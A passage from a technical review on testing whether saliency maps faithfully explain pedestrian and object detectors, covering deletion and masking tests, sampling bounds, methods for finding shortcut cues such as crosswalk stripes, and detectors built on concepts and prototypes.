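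A faithful map can also fail the weight test, because many networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, stayed correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should stay similar too. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the weight test, but better when the researchers covered regions of the image with a blurred copy. The weight test is therefore useful for rejecting a method whose maps stay the same when every weight is random, but not for ranking the methods that pass.

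### Deleting the highlighted regions

A deletion test removes pixels in order of their value on the map, highest first, and records the model's score for the target after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early and leave a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should produce a large area. For detectors, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a version called D-Deletion, which follows one box so that other objects of the same class don't keep the score high.

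Florez-Zela used D-Deletion to audit explanations of YOLOv8s on the driving datasets PIE and JAAD. The detector found 4,386 of 6,000 sampled pedestrians in PIE and 4,747 of 6,000 in JAAD. The audit covered 300 detections from each dataset, 100 from each third of the confidence range. A program zeroed up to half of each crop in 25 steps (the paper's list of settings gives 30%) and measured the area under f(x), the product of IoU and confidence.

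In PIE, the mean area for D-RISE maps rose from 0.083 in the least confident third of detections to 0.200 in the most confident third, and in JAAD from 0.039 to 0.161. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the most confident detections had the least faithful explanations.

However, the area under the deletion curve also depends on where the curve starts. Suppose two maps rank the pixels equally well, and the target scores fall in a straight line to zero, one from 0.9 and the other from 0.3. With the deletion range scaled to 1, the areas are 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 and 0.3 / 2 = 0.15, so the weaker detection's map appears three times as faithful. In the audit, the correlation between the area and f₀, the target score before any deletion, was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall.

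Dividing each area by f₀ would give 0.5 for both detections in the example, but the result becomes unstable when f₀ is close to zero. Florez-Zela therefore mainly compared detections of similar strength:

| Detection strength (f₀) | Detections, PIE / JAAD | Mean area, PIE minus JAAD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 |
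| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 |

Between 0.2 and 0.8, the area was larger in PIE than in JAAD, so by this measure the maps were less faithful in PIE. Matching on strength removes the main confound but leaves others, such as the size, lighting and occlusion of the pedestrians. Blackened pixels may also disturb the detector more in one dataset than in the other. Deleting pixels in random order in both datasets would help test this, but the audit compared D-RISE only with EigenCAM.

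EigenCAM did much worse, with a mean area of 0.350 against 0.112 for D-RISE. Its areas also correlated with f₀ (0.74), so the confound seems to come from the deletion test rather than from D-RISE. Florez-Zela concludes that developers should validate explanations separately for each set of driving conditions. That seems right even if something other than faithfulness causes the gap.

The deletion measure can also mislead when a model's score is near its maximum. The score may hardly move until most of the evidence has been removed, even if the map ranks that evidence correctly. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) found that such scores distorted the deletion measure for models that detect faked images, and used a measure based on the ranking of regions instead.

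A map can also get a good deletion result while missing part of what the detector relies on. Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images in which a square marker stood outside the upper right corner of each labelled object. About 30% of the training images showed the same kinds of object without a marker, and training treated these objects as background. The detector therefore learned to need both the object and the marker, and its AP fell from 83.41% on test images with markers to 34.73% on test images without them.

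In their examples, D-RISE often highlighted only the marker, but it still did well on deletion because removing the marker was enough to end the detection. For aeroplanes, its deletion area was 0.014, better than the 0.034 for the researchers' own method, VX-CODE. On insertion, D-RISE scored 0.680 and VX-CODE 0.891, because restoring the marker without the aeroplane did not bring the detection back. This comparison favours VX-CODE, because it builds its maps by adding whichever patch raises the score most, which is close to what insertion measures. The difference between the deletion and insertion results is still a good reason to run both tests.

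Either test also needs a baseline. Beemelmanns and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring regions first, then repeated the test with the lowest-scoring first, and compared both curves with those for random maps. All five of their methods beat the random maps. This is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that even maps from a fully randomised classifier did slightly better than random maps on deletion. A map from a randomised copy of the detector is a stricter baseline.

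### Masking named body parts

Deletion removes image regions in the order the saliency map ranks them, which may split a leg into scattered patches. Masking a whole named body part gives a result that a reviewer can compare directly with the list of permitted evidence. In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot (2026) made saliency maps and then masked body parts to see how accuracy changed.

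The researchers used images from drones flying over university campuses, not from cars. Their detector was a Cascade Mask R-CNN trained on the CrowdHuman photographs. They defined four overlapping body regions by height within each labelled box: the head was the top eighth, the upper body the top half, the lower body the bottom half, and the legs the bottom quarter. They filled each masked area with its average colour and kept detections with a confidence above 0.3.

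They made the maps with Ablation-CAM and averaged them after resizing the pedestrians to a common shape. For unmasked pedestrians, the highest values lay on the legs and the upper body scored fairly low. The accuracy figures gave a different picture:

| Masked part | Share of the box | AP | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.51% | 57.38% | 90.28% |
| Head | 1/8 | 81.98% | 55.09% | 87.45% |
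| Legs | 1/4 | 79.83% | 54.53% | 86.26% |
| Lower half | 1/2 | 68.37% | 49.74% | 80.52% |
| Upper half | 1/2 | 35.25% | 30.22% | 59.96% |

Masking the legs lowered AP by less than 7 points, while masking the upper half of the body lowered it by 51. Masking the lower half, which is the same size, with the same kind of fill lowered AP by only 18 points, so mask size alone does not explain the difference. A reviewer who had seen only the average map would probably have picked the wrong half of the body as more important.

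The AP figures need some caution. If missed pedestrians count as zero, AP can't be much higher than recall, so the two must have been calculated differently. Recall shows the same pattern, though, falling by 27 points for the upper half and by 8 for the lower.

Galdi and Giot suggest that the legs provide strong local cues while the upper body supplies the overall structure. When they masked the legs or the lower half, the highlighted area in their maps moved to the upper body, which offers some support for the idea that one part can stand in for another. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature at a time, so it could underrate evidence that several features share, but the study doesn't test this explanation directly.

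The result may not hold for a car's camera. A drone's camera points down at people, which shortens their legs in the image, and the researchers took their body proportions from an upright figure seen from the front. When Henriksson and colleagues pasted a box over the upper body in images from a car, AP fell far less. Misleading maps of this kind also occur in driving. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that their driving detector's attention also favoured the lower torso and legs, but they did not mask those parts separately.

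### The objection that masked images are unnatural

Masking part of an image can make it as unnatural for a detector as pasting in an object. Its training images probably included no people with a flat grey rectangle over the chest, so when the score falls, a deletion curve can't show whether the missing chest or the rectangle caused it. This problem affects deletion tests, body-part masks and D-RISE maps.

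Poolpol and colleagues show how serious the effect can be. They deleted patches of breast scans in the order given by each map and in random order, using several removal methods. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately.

| Order of deletion | Filled with an extreme dark value | Filled with the scan's lowest value | Left out of the network's calculation |
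|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When the researchers covered deleted patches with the extreme dark fill, using a map to choose which patches to delete was hardly better than choosing at random. The same maps did clearly better than random when the researchers left the patches out of the calculation instead, which is possible in a transformer because it processes the image as separate patches. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the exact values may not carry over to stronger models.

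The fill used for masked pixels can change the map itself. Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps of the same photographs with different fills, and in one photograph the choice changed how many people the map highlighted. But Yamauchi and colleagues got nearly identical curves from black and blurred fills. Testers can't assume the choice is harmless, but they can easily try a second fill.

One reply to the objection is to use a more natural-looking fill. A blurred copy keeps the colours of the scene, but the blur must be strong enough to hide the object. Brunke and colleagues warn that classifiers can still recognise objects at the blur levels some earlier studies used. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) repeats its deletion tests with noisy linear imputation, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*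 (2026) computes a separate noise fill for each image. In-painting generates a plausible background, but it can introduce a new cue, such as a kerb or part of a leg, so someone has to inspect the results.

Another reply is to retrain the model on masked images so that masks are familiar to it. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes this test, called remove-and-retrain, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the saliency map found the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. But the new classifier may learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so the test is weak evidence about why the detector to be deployed made a particular detection.

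For that purpose, a harmless edit of the same kind, as in the occlusion tests, is a more useful control. Suppose a detection has a target score of 0.9. Masking the legs lowers it to 0.5, and a mask of the same size, shape and fill on plain road nearby lowers it to 0.8. This suggests that the edit itself causes about 0.1 of the 0.4 drop, leaving 0.3 for the legs. The estimate assumes that the mask is equally disruptive in both places, so the reviewer should try several positions. Galdi and Giot's two halves of the body form a matched pair, so the difference between their drops is stronger evidence than either drop alone.

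The objection is also weaker for masks that look like real obstructions than for thousands of random black squares. Parked cars and bins often hide people's legs, so covering the legs with a photographed bin tests a situation the detector will have to handle on the road.

### When to discard an explanation

There are no agreed pass marks for these checks. Developers should therefore set their own limits before they see the maps, using detections that they won't audit later. The following rules are a reasonable starting point:

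| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The target score on the unmasked crop is 0.2 or less | Don't explain the crop; use a larger one or the full image |
| New masks change which named region ranks first | Use more masks, and discard the map if the order still changes |
| The map's correlation with the average mask is above 0.8 | Discard the map |
| The map stays nearly the same when every weight is random | Stop using the method on this detector |
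| Deletion or insertion does no better than with a map from a randomised detector | Discard the map |
| Masking the top-ranked region costs less than an equal mask on a low-ranked one, with two different fills | Discard the map and keep the masking results |
| The two fills give opposite answers | Record the explanation as inconclusive |

A reviewer should compare deletion areas only between detections of similar strength. The reviewer should also report how many maps failed each check, because readers could otherwise mistake the few that passed for a typical sample.

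A reviewer should never discard a map for highlighting something the detector isn't supposed to use. If a map of a pedestrian detection has its highest scores on the crossing and passes these checks, the reviewer has found evidence of a shortcut. If the map fails, the detector may still rely on the crossing, so the reviewer should mask the stripes directly.

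## Searching many correct detections for recurring shortcuts

A saliency map that passes the checks shows what mattered for one detection. To learn how often a detector relies on crossings, or whether it uses a shortcut nobody has thought of, developers have to examine many detections. A random sample gives an estimate of how common shortcuts are, and an automated search through many more maps can find patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Developers still need to experiment on a particular cue to prove that it matters.

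### Drawing the sample

Reviewers tend to notice striking maps, such as one with all its high scores on a shop sign. Such a map can reveal a shortcut, but a collection of maps chosen for being striking doesn't show how common the shortcut is. Developers should therefore draw the sample at random, before anyone has seen the maps.

A simple random sample would contain mostly easy cases, because most correct detections probably show people in good light with nothing in front of them. Shortcuts probably matter more when the body is small or partly hidden. It makes sense to sort the correct detections into strata by distance, occlusion, light and confidence, and draw at random within each stratum. Two levels of each factor give 16 strata.

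Drawing the same number of cases from every stratum over-represents the rare ones, so the overall rate needs to be weighted by each stratum's share of correct detections. Suppose fully visible people make up 90% of correct detections and partly hidden people make up the other 10%. Reviewers examine 150 cases from each stratum and find no shortcuts in the first and 15 in the second. The raw rate is 15 in 300, or 5%, but the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%. The report should also give the 10% rate for partly hidden people, because readers can't tell it from the overall rate.

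The sample of detections should include only one frame per person, because 300 successive video frames of 30 people provide little more information than 30 frames, one of each person.

### How much a clean sample can rule out

If a share p of correct detections rests on a shortcut, the chance that n random cases include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

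p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound of about 3/n assumes that reviewers notice every shortcut in the sample. If they notice only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s).

| Cases examined, no shortcut found | Bound if reviewers notice all | Bound if reviewers notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 15% | 24% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |

The table includes a row for 19 cases because 300 cases spread evenly over 16 strata leave about 19 in each. A clean sample of 300 can therefore support a claim about the detector as a whole, but hardly any claim about a single stratum, such as half-hidden people at night. A 1% bound in every stratum would take about 4,800 cases. The overall 1% bound also requires each stratum to have its natural share of the sample, because taking equal numbers from strata of unequal size gives a weaker bound.

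Developers can estimate s by planting shortcuts. They can train a copy of the detector on images with an added marker, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with coloured dots, and mix some of its detections into the sample without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers notice 30 of 50 planted cases, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 45%. Using 45% would raise the bound for 300 cases to 2.2%. This correction may still be too small, because reviewers will probably notice a bright dot more often than a kerb.

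Discarding maps that fail the faithfulness checks also shrinks the sample. If reviewers discard 60 of 300 maps, the bound for the remaining 240 is 1.2%, and it applies only to the kinds of detection those maps could explain. The sample is still useful if reviewers find a few shortcuts, since three cases in 300 give an estimate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2.6%.

At five minutes per case, 3,000 cases would take 250 hours. The gradient method ODAM needs about 2 milliseconds per map, so it could produce 100,000 maps in under four minutes. The practical difficulty is therefore deciding which maps a person should look at.

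### Measuring the saliency on permitted evidence

A simple way to sort the maps is by the share of total saliency that lies on the permitted evidence. This requires an outline of each body, from segmentation labels or another model. Dreyer and colleagues calculated a related measure for a detector, the context score, which is the share of relevance outside the bounding box.

The share needs a reference point, because some methods give positive values to regions that the detector doesn't use. In the four-cell D-RISE example, the sound detector used only the body, but the body cells had values of 0.70 and 0.50 out of a total of 1.80, a share of 67%. The share was 44% for the detector that relied on the kerb. A minimum threshold of 80% would have flagged both detectors.

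The share also depends on size, since a distant pedestrian covers few cells of a coarse map and some of the saliency falls on the road around her. Reviewers should therefore compare shares within a stratum and start with the lowest. This comparison will still miss any shortcut on the body, such as a white shirt.

### Clustering the maps

A reviewer who looks at maps one at a time can easily miss a pattern that appears in one map out of a hundred. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group similar maps so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each group. It works as follows:

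1. Compute a map for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones most similar to it, and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links.
4. Look for a jump between successive eigenvalues. If the maps formed k completely separate groups, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap, so the sign to look for is k small eigenvalues followed by a clear gap.
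5. Inspect examples from each group.

For the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One group centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. Shrinking both shapes to the same size puts the tag in different places, so a single shortcut can produce more than one group.

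SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had ignored the tag. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. Some detectors also pad camera frames to a fixed shape, so they could learn something similar.

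A group may reflect something other than a shortcut, such as whether people were photographed from the front or the side. The sample also has to be large enough. A shortcut behind 1% of detections contributes about three maps to a sample of 300, which are unlikely to form a group, but about 1,000 maps to a sample of 100,000. Because SpRAy compares where the high values lie, it works best for cues that appear in a regular position. For a detector, that probably means cropping and resizing each map around its box before clustering.

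### Finding suspicious patches with a simpler model

SpRAy as published needs access to the network's layers, which a supplier may refuse. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by training a simpler model for the same task, looking for shortcuts in it, and then testing those shortcuts on the closed model. It is the only one of these search methods that was tested on driving images in its original paper.

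The images came from A2D2, a collection of 41,277 labelled street scenes. The task was to decide whether an image contained a car. Images with at least 2% car pixels counted as "car", those with at most 0.3% counted as "no car", and the researchers discarded the rest. The closed model was a ResNet-50 classifier with 97.5% accuracy. The stand-in, with 97.0% accuracy, was a BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that scores each 17-by-17-pixel patch separately and averages the scores. Because the patches don't interact, these scores show exactly how much each patch contributed to the stand-in's answer.

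The researchers looked for patches whose "car" score was in the top 1% but which contained no part of a car according to the segmentation labels. Many showed plants, buildings or rubbish bins, and one showed a kerb. Most of the patches came from the sides of the road. The researchers then copied each patch to 198 positions in its original image, one position at a time, and ran both models on each altered image.

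Pasting suspicious patches into images without a car raised the stand-in's rate of false "car" answers from 37% to 65%, and the closed model's from 10% to 20%. Pasting creates artificial edges, so the researchers also tried ordinary patches without cars, and suspicious patches with their pixels shuffled or averaged. All of these caused false answers from the closed model less often than the intact suspicious patches did, so the edges explain only part of the effect. The closed model was most sensitive to patches in the lower left of the image, where oncoming cars usually appear, and patches above street level had little effect on it.

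The experiment shows that parts of the roadside can make the classifier more likely to answer "car". It doesn't show that the classifier's correct "car" answers depended on them, since adding a patch to an image that already contained a car changed almost nothing. Testing that would require removing the roadside cues from images with cars. The stand-in is limited to cues that fit into a small patch, so it could find a piece of kerb but not the layout of a whole junction. The method doesn't require access to the inside of the closed model, but it does require the training data and segmentation labels.

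### Comparing the maps of three models

If developers already suspect a cue, they can train models for comparison. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, call their version of this OSCAR. To adapt it to a suspicion about crossings, a developer would need three models:

- the audited model, which recognises pedestrians;
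- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which pedestrians are no more common on crossings than elsewhere;
- a cue model, trained on the same balanced data to recognise crossings.

OSCAR divides each image into cells, averages the saliency in each cell and ranks the cells. The median rank of each cell over all test images gives one ranking per model. The audited model and the cue model may agree simply because both look at the middle of the road, so OSCAR calculates a partial correlation, which removes whatever the reference model explains:

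ρ = (r_AC − r_AR × r_CR) / √[(1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_CR²)]

The r values are ordinary correlations between the rankings of the audited model (A), the cue model (C) and the reference model (R). If r_AC is 0.7, r_AR is 0.4 and r_CR is 0.3, then ρ is 0.58 / 0.87, or about 0.66. A high ρ suggests that the audited model relies on the same regions as the cue model for reasons the task doesn't explain.

Achara and colleagues tested this on classifiers for hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In each case they skewed the training data so that the answer was strongly associated with the person's sex. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. When they added more counterexamples to the training data, the correlations fell, as expected if they measure reliance on the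 shortcut.

They also found that a network can contain information about a cue without relying on it heavily. In one test on faces, a simple classifier predicted the person's sex from the skewed model's internal features with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for the balanced model was 0.972, although that model relied on the shortcut far less.

OSCAR's reported p-values are probably too small, because the test shuffles the cells as if they were independent, but neighbouring cells usually have similar saliency. The method also assumes that the images line up, as cropped faces and chest X-rays roughly do, but a crossing can be anywhere in a street scene.

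Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore made the same comparison for each image separately, producing one map of the regions that support the match with the cue model and another of those that support the match with the reference model. They then sorted these pairs of maps into eight groups, mainly with non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows an image to belong partly to several groups.

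They tried this on two network designs and five sets of images, covering faces, chest X-rays, tissue samples, skin lesions, and birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of the ten most typical images in one group of faces, nine were male, eight were blond, and the classifier got nine wrong. They also used each group's error rate to rank new images by risk. In nearly all their comparisons, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained clearly more than 20% of the errors. This is useful for finding failures, but someone auditing correct detections would also have to inspect the groups with few errors.

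The maps seem to locate proper evidence more reliably than shortcuts. For one bird classifier, hiding the regions that matched the reference model lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Hiding the regions that matched the cue model raised accuracy by 1.3 points. If those regions carried the shortcut, hiding them should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups, such as land birds on land and land birds on water. With the group-level maps, the gap narrowed in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network and widened in the other seven. Hiding regions can disturb a network for other reasons, so this result is not decisive.

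One possible cause is how the maps combine the two models. A region gets a high value if both models rank it higher than expected or if both rank it lower than expected. Some highlighted regions may therefore be ones that neither model uses much.

SpRAy, the patch method, OSCAR and the shortcut groups were all developed on classifiers, and none of the four studies tested its method on a detector. A detector can return many boxes for one image, so each method would need a separate map for each box, with the crops resized to the same dimensions.

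### The dispute over unknown shortcuts

OSCAR and the shortcut groups only work if someone names the cue first. SpRAy and the patch method don't need a named cue, but a person still has to recognise the shortcut in the results. The main evidence that people often fail to recognise it is a 2022 study in which Adebayo and colleagues planted a tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur in training images.

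The study compared saliency maps from classifiers that relied on a planted cue with maps from classifiers that didn't, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. It scored the similarity between maps on a scale where 1 means identical. When the cue was a tag on hand X-rays, maps from the classifiers that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. When the cue was blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the researchers knew exactly where the blur was.

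The maps also raised false alarms. The results for photographs of dogs with a tag were:

| Method | Similarity to the ideal map, classifier relies on the tag | Similarity to the ideal map, classifier doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the maps matched the tag slightly better when the classifier ignored it. A reviewer who saw such a map would wrongly conclude that the classifier had a shortcut. Some of the similarity may come from the large empty areas that sparse maps share, which would make this measure less informative without making the maps more reliable.

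Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by comparing the two kinds of classifier on images without the cue. For hand X-rays in the tag experiment, the two classifiers' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four methods. The researchers concluded that such maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut. The maps did differ, since values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. But a reviewer with only one classifier has nothing to compare its maps with, and two sound classifiers might also produce different maps.

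SmoothGrad maps may have made some participants more cautious. Without any warning about shortcuts, people who saw the maps gave the sound dog-breed classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5 and the one with a shortcut a 3, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. Adebayo and colleagues reasonably did not count a 3 as rejecting the classifier. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, so experienced auditors might do better.

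*Explainer Divergence Scores* (Cardozo and colleagues, 2022) argued that measures like these are hard to interpret and can't be compared between different kinds of explanation. It proposed a score, based on information theory, that measures how much the explanations of a model with a shortcut differ from those of a model without one. On two image datasets, explanations often contained substantial information about the shortcut, but in a form people usually couldn't see.

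The two results are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues show that people and simple similarity measures can miss a shortcut, which does not prove that the maps contain no trace of it. Cardozo and colleagues show that the maps often do contain a trace, but their comparison needs some models known to have the shortcut and others known to lack it. An auditor who receives one detector with an unknown shortcut does not have these models to compare.

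In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measure how much an audited model's output changes when they hide a named property, such as eyeglasses or a dog. A separate model, trained on images and text, finds 50 pictures that show the property and locates it in each one. The program then covers the property with whichever of seven fills removes it best.

To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained a classifier at each rate. As expected, the average effect of hiding real properties fell as the classifiers came to depend on the block, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. The paper is inconsistent about whether the correlation is with accuracy on images without the block or with the accuracy gap between images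 with and without it. The corresponding correlations for TCAV, the concept activation method in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, were 0.27 and −0.42.

Tokas and colleagues could see that something had displaced the real evidence without having to name the block. But the method didn't identify the block, and they could see the fall only because they had a series of classifiers to compare. The method also can't hide a property that has no location, such as lighting. It may work for some kinds of blur, since one of the properties the researchers tested was "blurry", and the three skateboard photographs that scored highest for it all showed motion blur. But someone would still have to think of blur before testing for it.

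A detector audit can look for displaced evidence without needing a series of models, by hiding the pedestrian's whole body and checking the score. If most of the score remains, something other than the body is enough to produce it, though the test doesn't identify what. A harmless edit of the same size helps to show whether the mask itself is responsible. The test misses shortcuts on the body and cues that the detector needs in addition to the body, because the score then falls as it would for a sound detector.

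On this evidence, saliency maps are a reasonable way to find possible shortcuts based on cues that are easy to see, such as a tag. If the maps show no shortcut, that is much weaker evidence that there is none, especially for cues without a distinct shape, such as a blurred background or the colour of street lighting.

### From suspicion to finding

Suppose SpRAy groups together several hundred pedestrians whose maps have high scores on the stripes of a crossing. The developers should first write down what they expect if the detector relies on the stripes, for example that it will miss more people when the stripes are removed. They should then test this on new images, because the images that suggested the pattern are likely to exaggerate it. Rosenzweig and colleagues pasted each patch back into the image it came from, so their test doesn't show how well the patches would work in other scenes.

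Each new image needs two edited versions, one with the stripes painted over and one with an equal area of plain road repainted. In an invented example with 400 pedestrians on crossings, the detector finds 46 people only in the version that keeps the stripes and 6 only in the version without them. It treats the other 348 the same way in both. The stripes therefore account for a net loss of 40 people in 400, or 10 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 6.6 to 13.4 points, calculated from

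standard error = √[(46 + 6) − (46 − 6)² / 400] / 400 ≈ 0.017

The opposite test adds the cue where there is no pedestrian. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to find which classifiers relied on a planted cue. They treated a model as normal if adding the cue changed fewer than 10% of its answers. That limit suited their comparison but is far too lenient for a car, since a detector could pass while reporting a person on almost one in ten empty crossings. Developers should set the limit according to what a false or missed detection would cause on the road.

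A search that produces many candidates also needs a stricter standard of proof. If developers test 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect one to look like a shortcut by chance. If they divide the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here, the risk of any false finding is limited to about 5%. Developers can also repeat the promising tests on another set of images.

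Changing only one cue is hardest when the cue, like lighting, has no specific location in the image. Filming the same street at dusk changes the light, but the traffic and people's clothes may change too. Developers can ask the same people to walk the same route in the same clothes under different lighting. They can also change only the light in a simulator, but simulated images look less like those from a real camera.

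## Models built to give their reasons

Reviewers use saliency maps, masking tests and searches for recurring shortcuts on models trained only to return the right boxes. Developers can instead design a model that must compute its output from concepts. These are properties people can name, such as "leg" or "close to a cyclist", each tied to part of the model's internal state. A reviewer can then read the concept values behind an output directly. The values still need checking, because a number labelled "leg" may not measure legs.

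### A detector that compares features with body parts

Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), applied this idea to pedestrian detection. Feifel argues that engineers can't check an ordinary network part by part. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires them to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but learned weights can't be traced to requirements in this way. A layer that compares image features with a "head" vector has a specific function, so engineers can write a requirement for it and test it.

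Feifel built two ordinary detectors as baselines. The first, CSO, predicts for each point of a grid how likely it is to be the centre of a pedestrian, how large the box should be and a small correction to the box's position. The second, CSOS, also labels the body parts in the image and rejects any box that contains none. This makes the boxes more plausible, but Feifel still counts CSOS as a baseline because nothing in its training organises the features behind those labels.

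The concept-based detector, CPD, learns a vector for each body part and measures how far the features at each point are from it:

Δ = Σ (zₖ − xₖ)²

Here z is the list of features at the point and x is the vector for the body part. In an invented example with two features, the vector for "head" is (0.9, 0.1) and the vector for "leg" is (0.2, 0.8). A point with features (0.8, 0.2) has a distance of 0.02 from "head" and 0.72 from "leg", so the detector labels it as a head, and a reviewer can see from the two distances how close the decision was.

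These distances mean little unless training places features of the same body part close together and keeps other features away. The usual training loss for classification only rewards the right answer, so the features of two heads can end up further apart than those of a head and a leg. Feifel adds one term to the loss that pulls features towards the vector for their own body part and another that pushes all other features away from it. The background has no vector, so the features of a road or a wall only have to stay away from the body-part vectors.

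Feifel proposes two assurance metrics to test whether this worked. The filtered mean IoU compares the predicted body parts with the labelled ones. For each part, it calculates one IoU from the summed areas of all pedestrians in a category such as "clearly visible in the foreground", and then averages over the parts. The cluster quality measures the arrangement of the features themselves:

CQ = (b − a) / max(a, b)

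For the strict version, a is the distance within which 99% of a body part's own features lie, and b is the distance within which only 1% of other features lie. Using percentiles keeps a few stray features from determining the result. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the cluster quality is 0.6. If a is still 0.2 but b is 0.1, the groups overlap and the value is −0.5. The dissertation prints the numerator of the strict version the other way round, which would give good clusters a negative score.

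Feifel reports that the interpretable detectors reach state-of-the-art accuracy and generalise better than ordinary ones. Another version, ConDA, learned from labelled synthetic images and unlabelled photographs of real streets. In one illustration, random black and white specks made a state-of-the-art detector miss a pedestrian directly in front of the car, while ConDA still found the person and labelled the body parts. One example isn't enough to tell how often each detector fails, and ConDA's training differed in more than its use of concepts. Feifel also compares each new detector with a baseline of similar design, which better isolates what the concepts contribute.

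High cluster quality doesn't show what the features respond to, either. Features labelled "leg" may partly encode the kerb below the foot. They could still form a tight cluster and match the labelled legs well, as long as legs and kerbs appear together. A reviewer would have to hide the kerb and see whether the distance to "leg" changes.

It also matters whether the concepts determine the detection score. In CPD, the comparison with body parts produces an additional output, which simple rules combine with the predicted boxes. The body parts can therefore support or reject a box, but the box's original score may still depend on a crossing. PPD, an earlier detector by Feifel, instead learns four prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for the centre of a pedestrian, and calculates the score from a weighted sum of the similarities to them. But nobody specifies what each prototype stands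 for, so one of them could represent a person on a crossing.

### Prototypes for whole classes

*PIEDet* (2026) also uses prototypes, but for whole object classes. The detector examines the image at several scales and has one prototype per class, plus one for the background, at each scale. The class score at a point is

S = σ(z · p + b)

where z is the list of features, p is the class prototype, b is a constant for the class and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The detector uses S to classify the object, and a map of S over the image serves as the explanation. Producing the map requires no masks or gradients.

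Training adds two terms to the usual losses. One keeps the prototypes for different classes roughly at right angles, so that a feature is less likely to match several at once. The other trains the model to match points inside a labelled box to the prototype for that class and points outside all boxes to the background.

The second term treats almost everything inside a pedestrian's box as "person", including the road visible between the legs. Training with this term tends to make the maps highlight objects, so a highlighted body gives a reviewer weak evidence that the detector used the body.

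The design did not reduce accuracy. On ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in low light, AP was 69.1%, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary detector YOLOv8. AP was 76.0% compared with 74.4% on real hazy scenes, and 66.3% compared with 62.3% on ordinary photographs. The reported training setup uses a single random seed, so the smallest gain, on hazy scenes, may be partly due to chance.

The maps were less successful in tests of faithfulness. The table compares them with maps from ODAM, the gradient method that explains a finished detector. Higher values are better for insertion and lower values for deletion:

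| Test | ODAM, low light | PIEDet, low light | ODAM, haze | PIEDet, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
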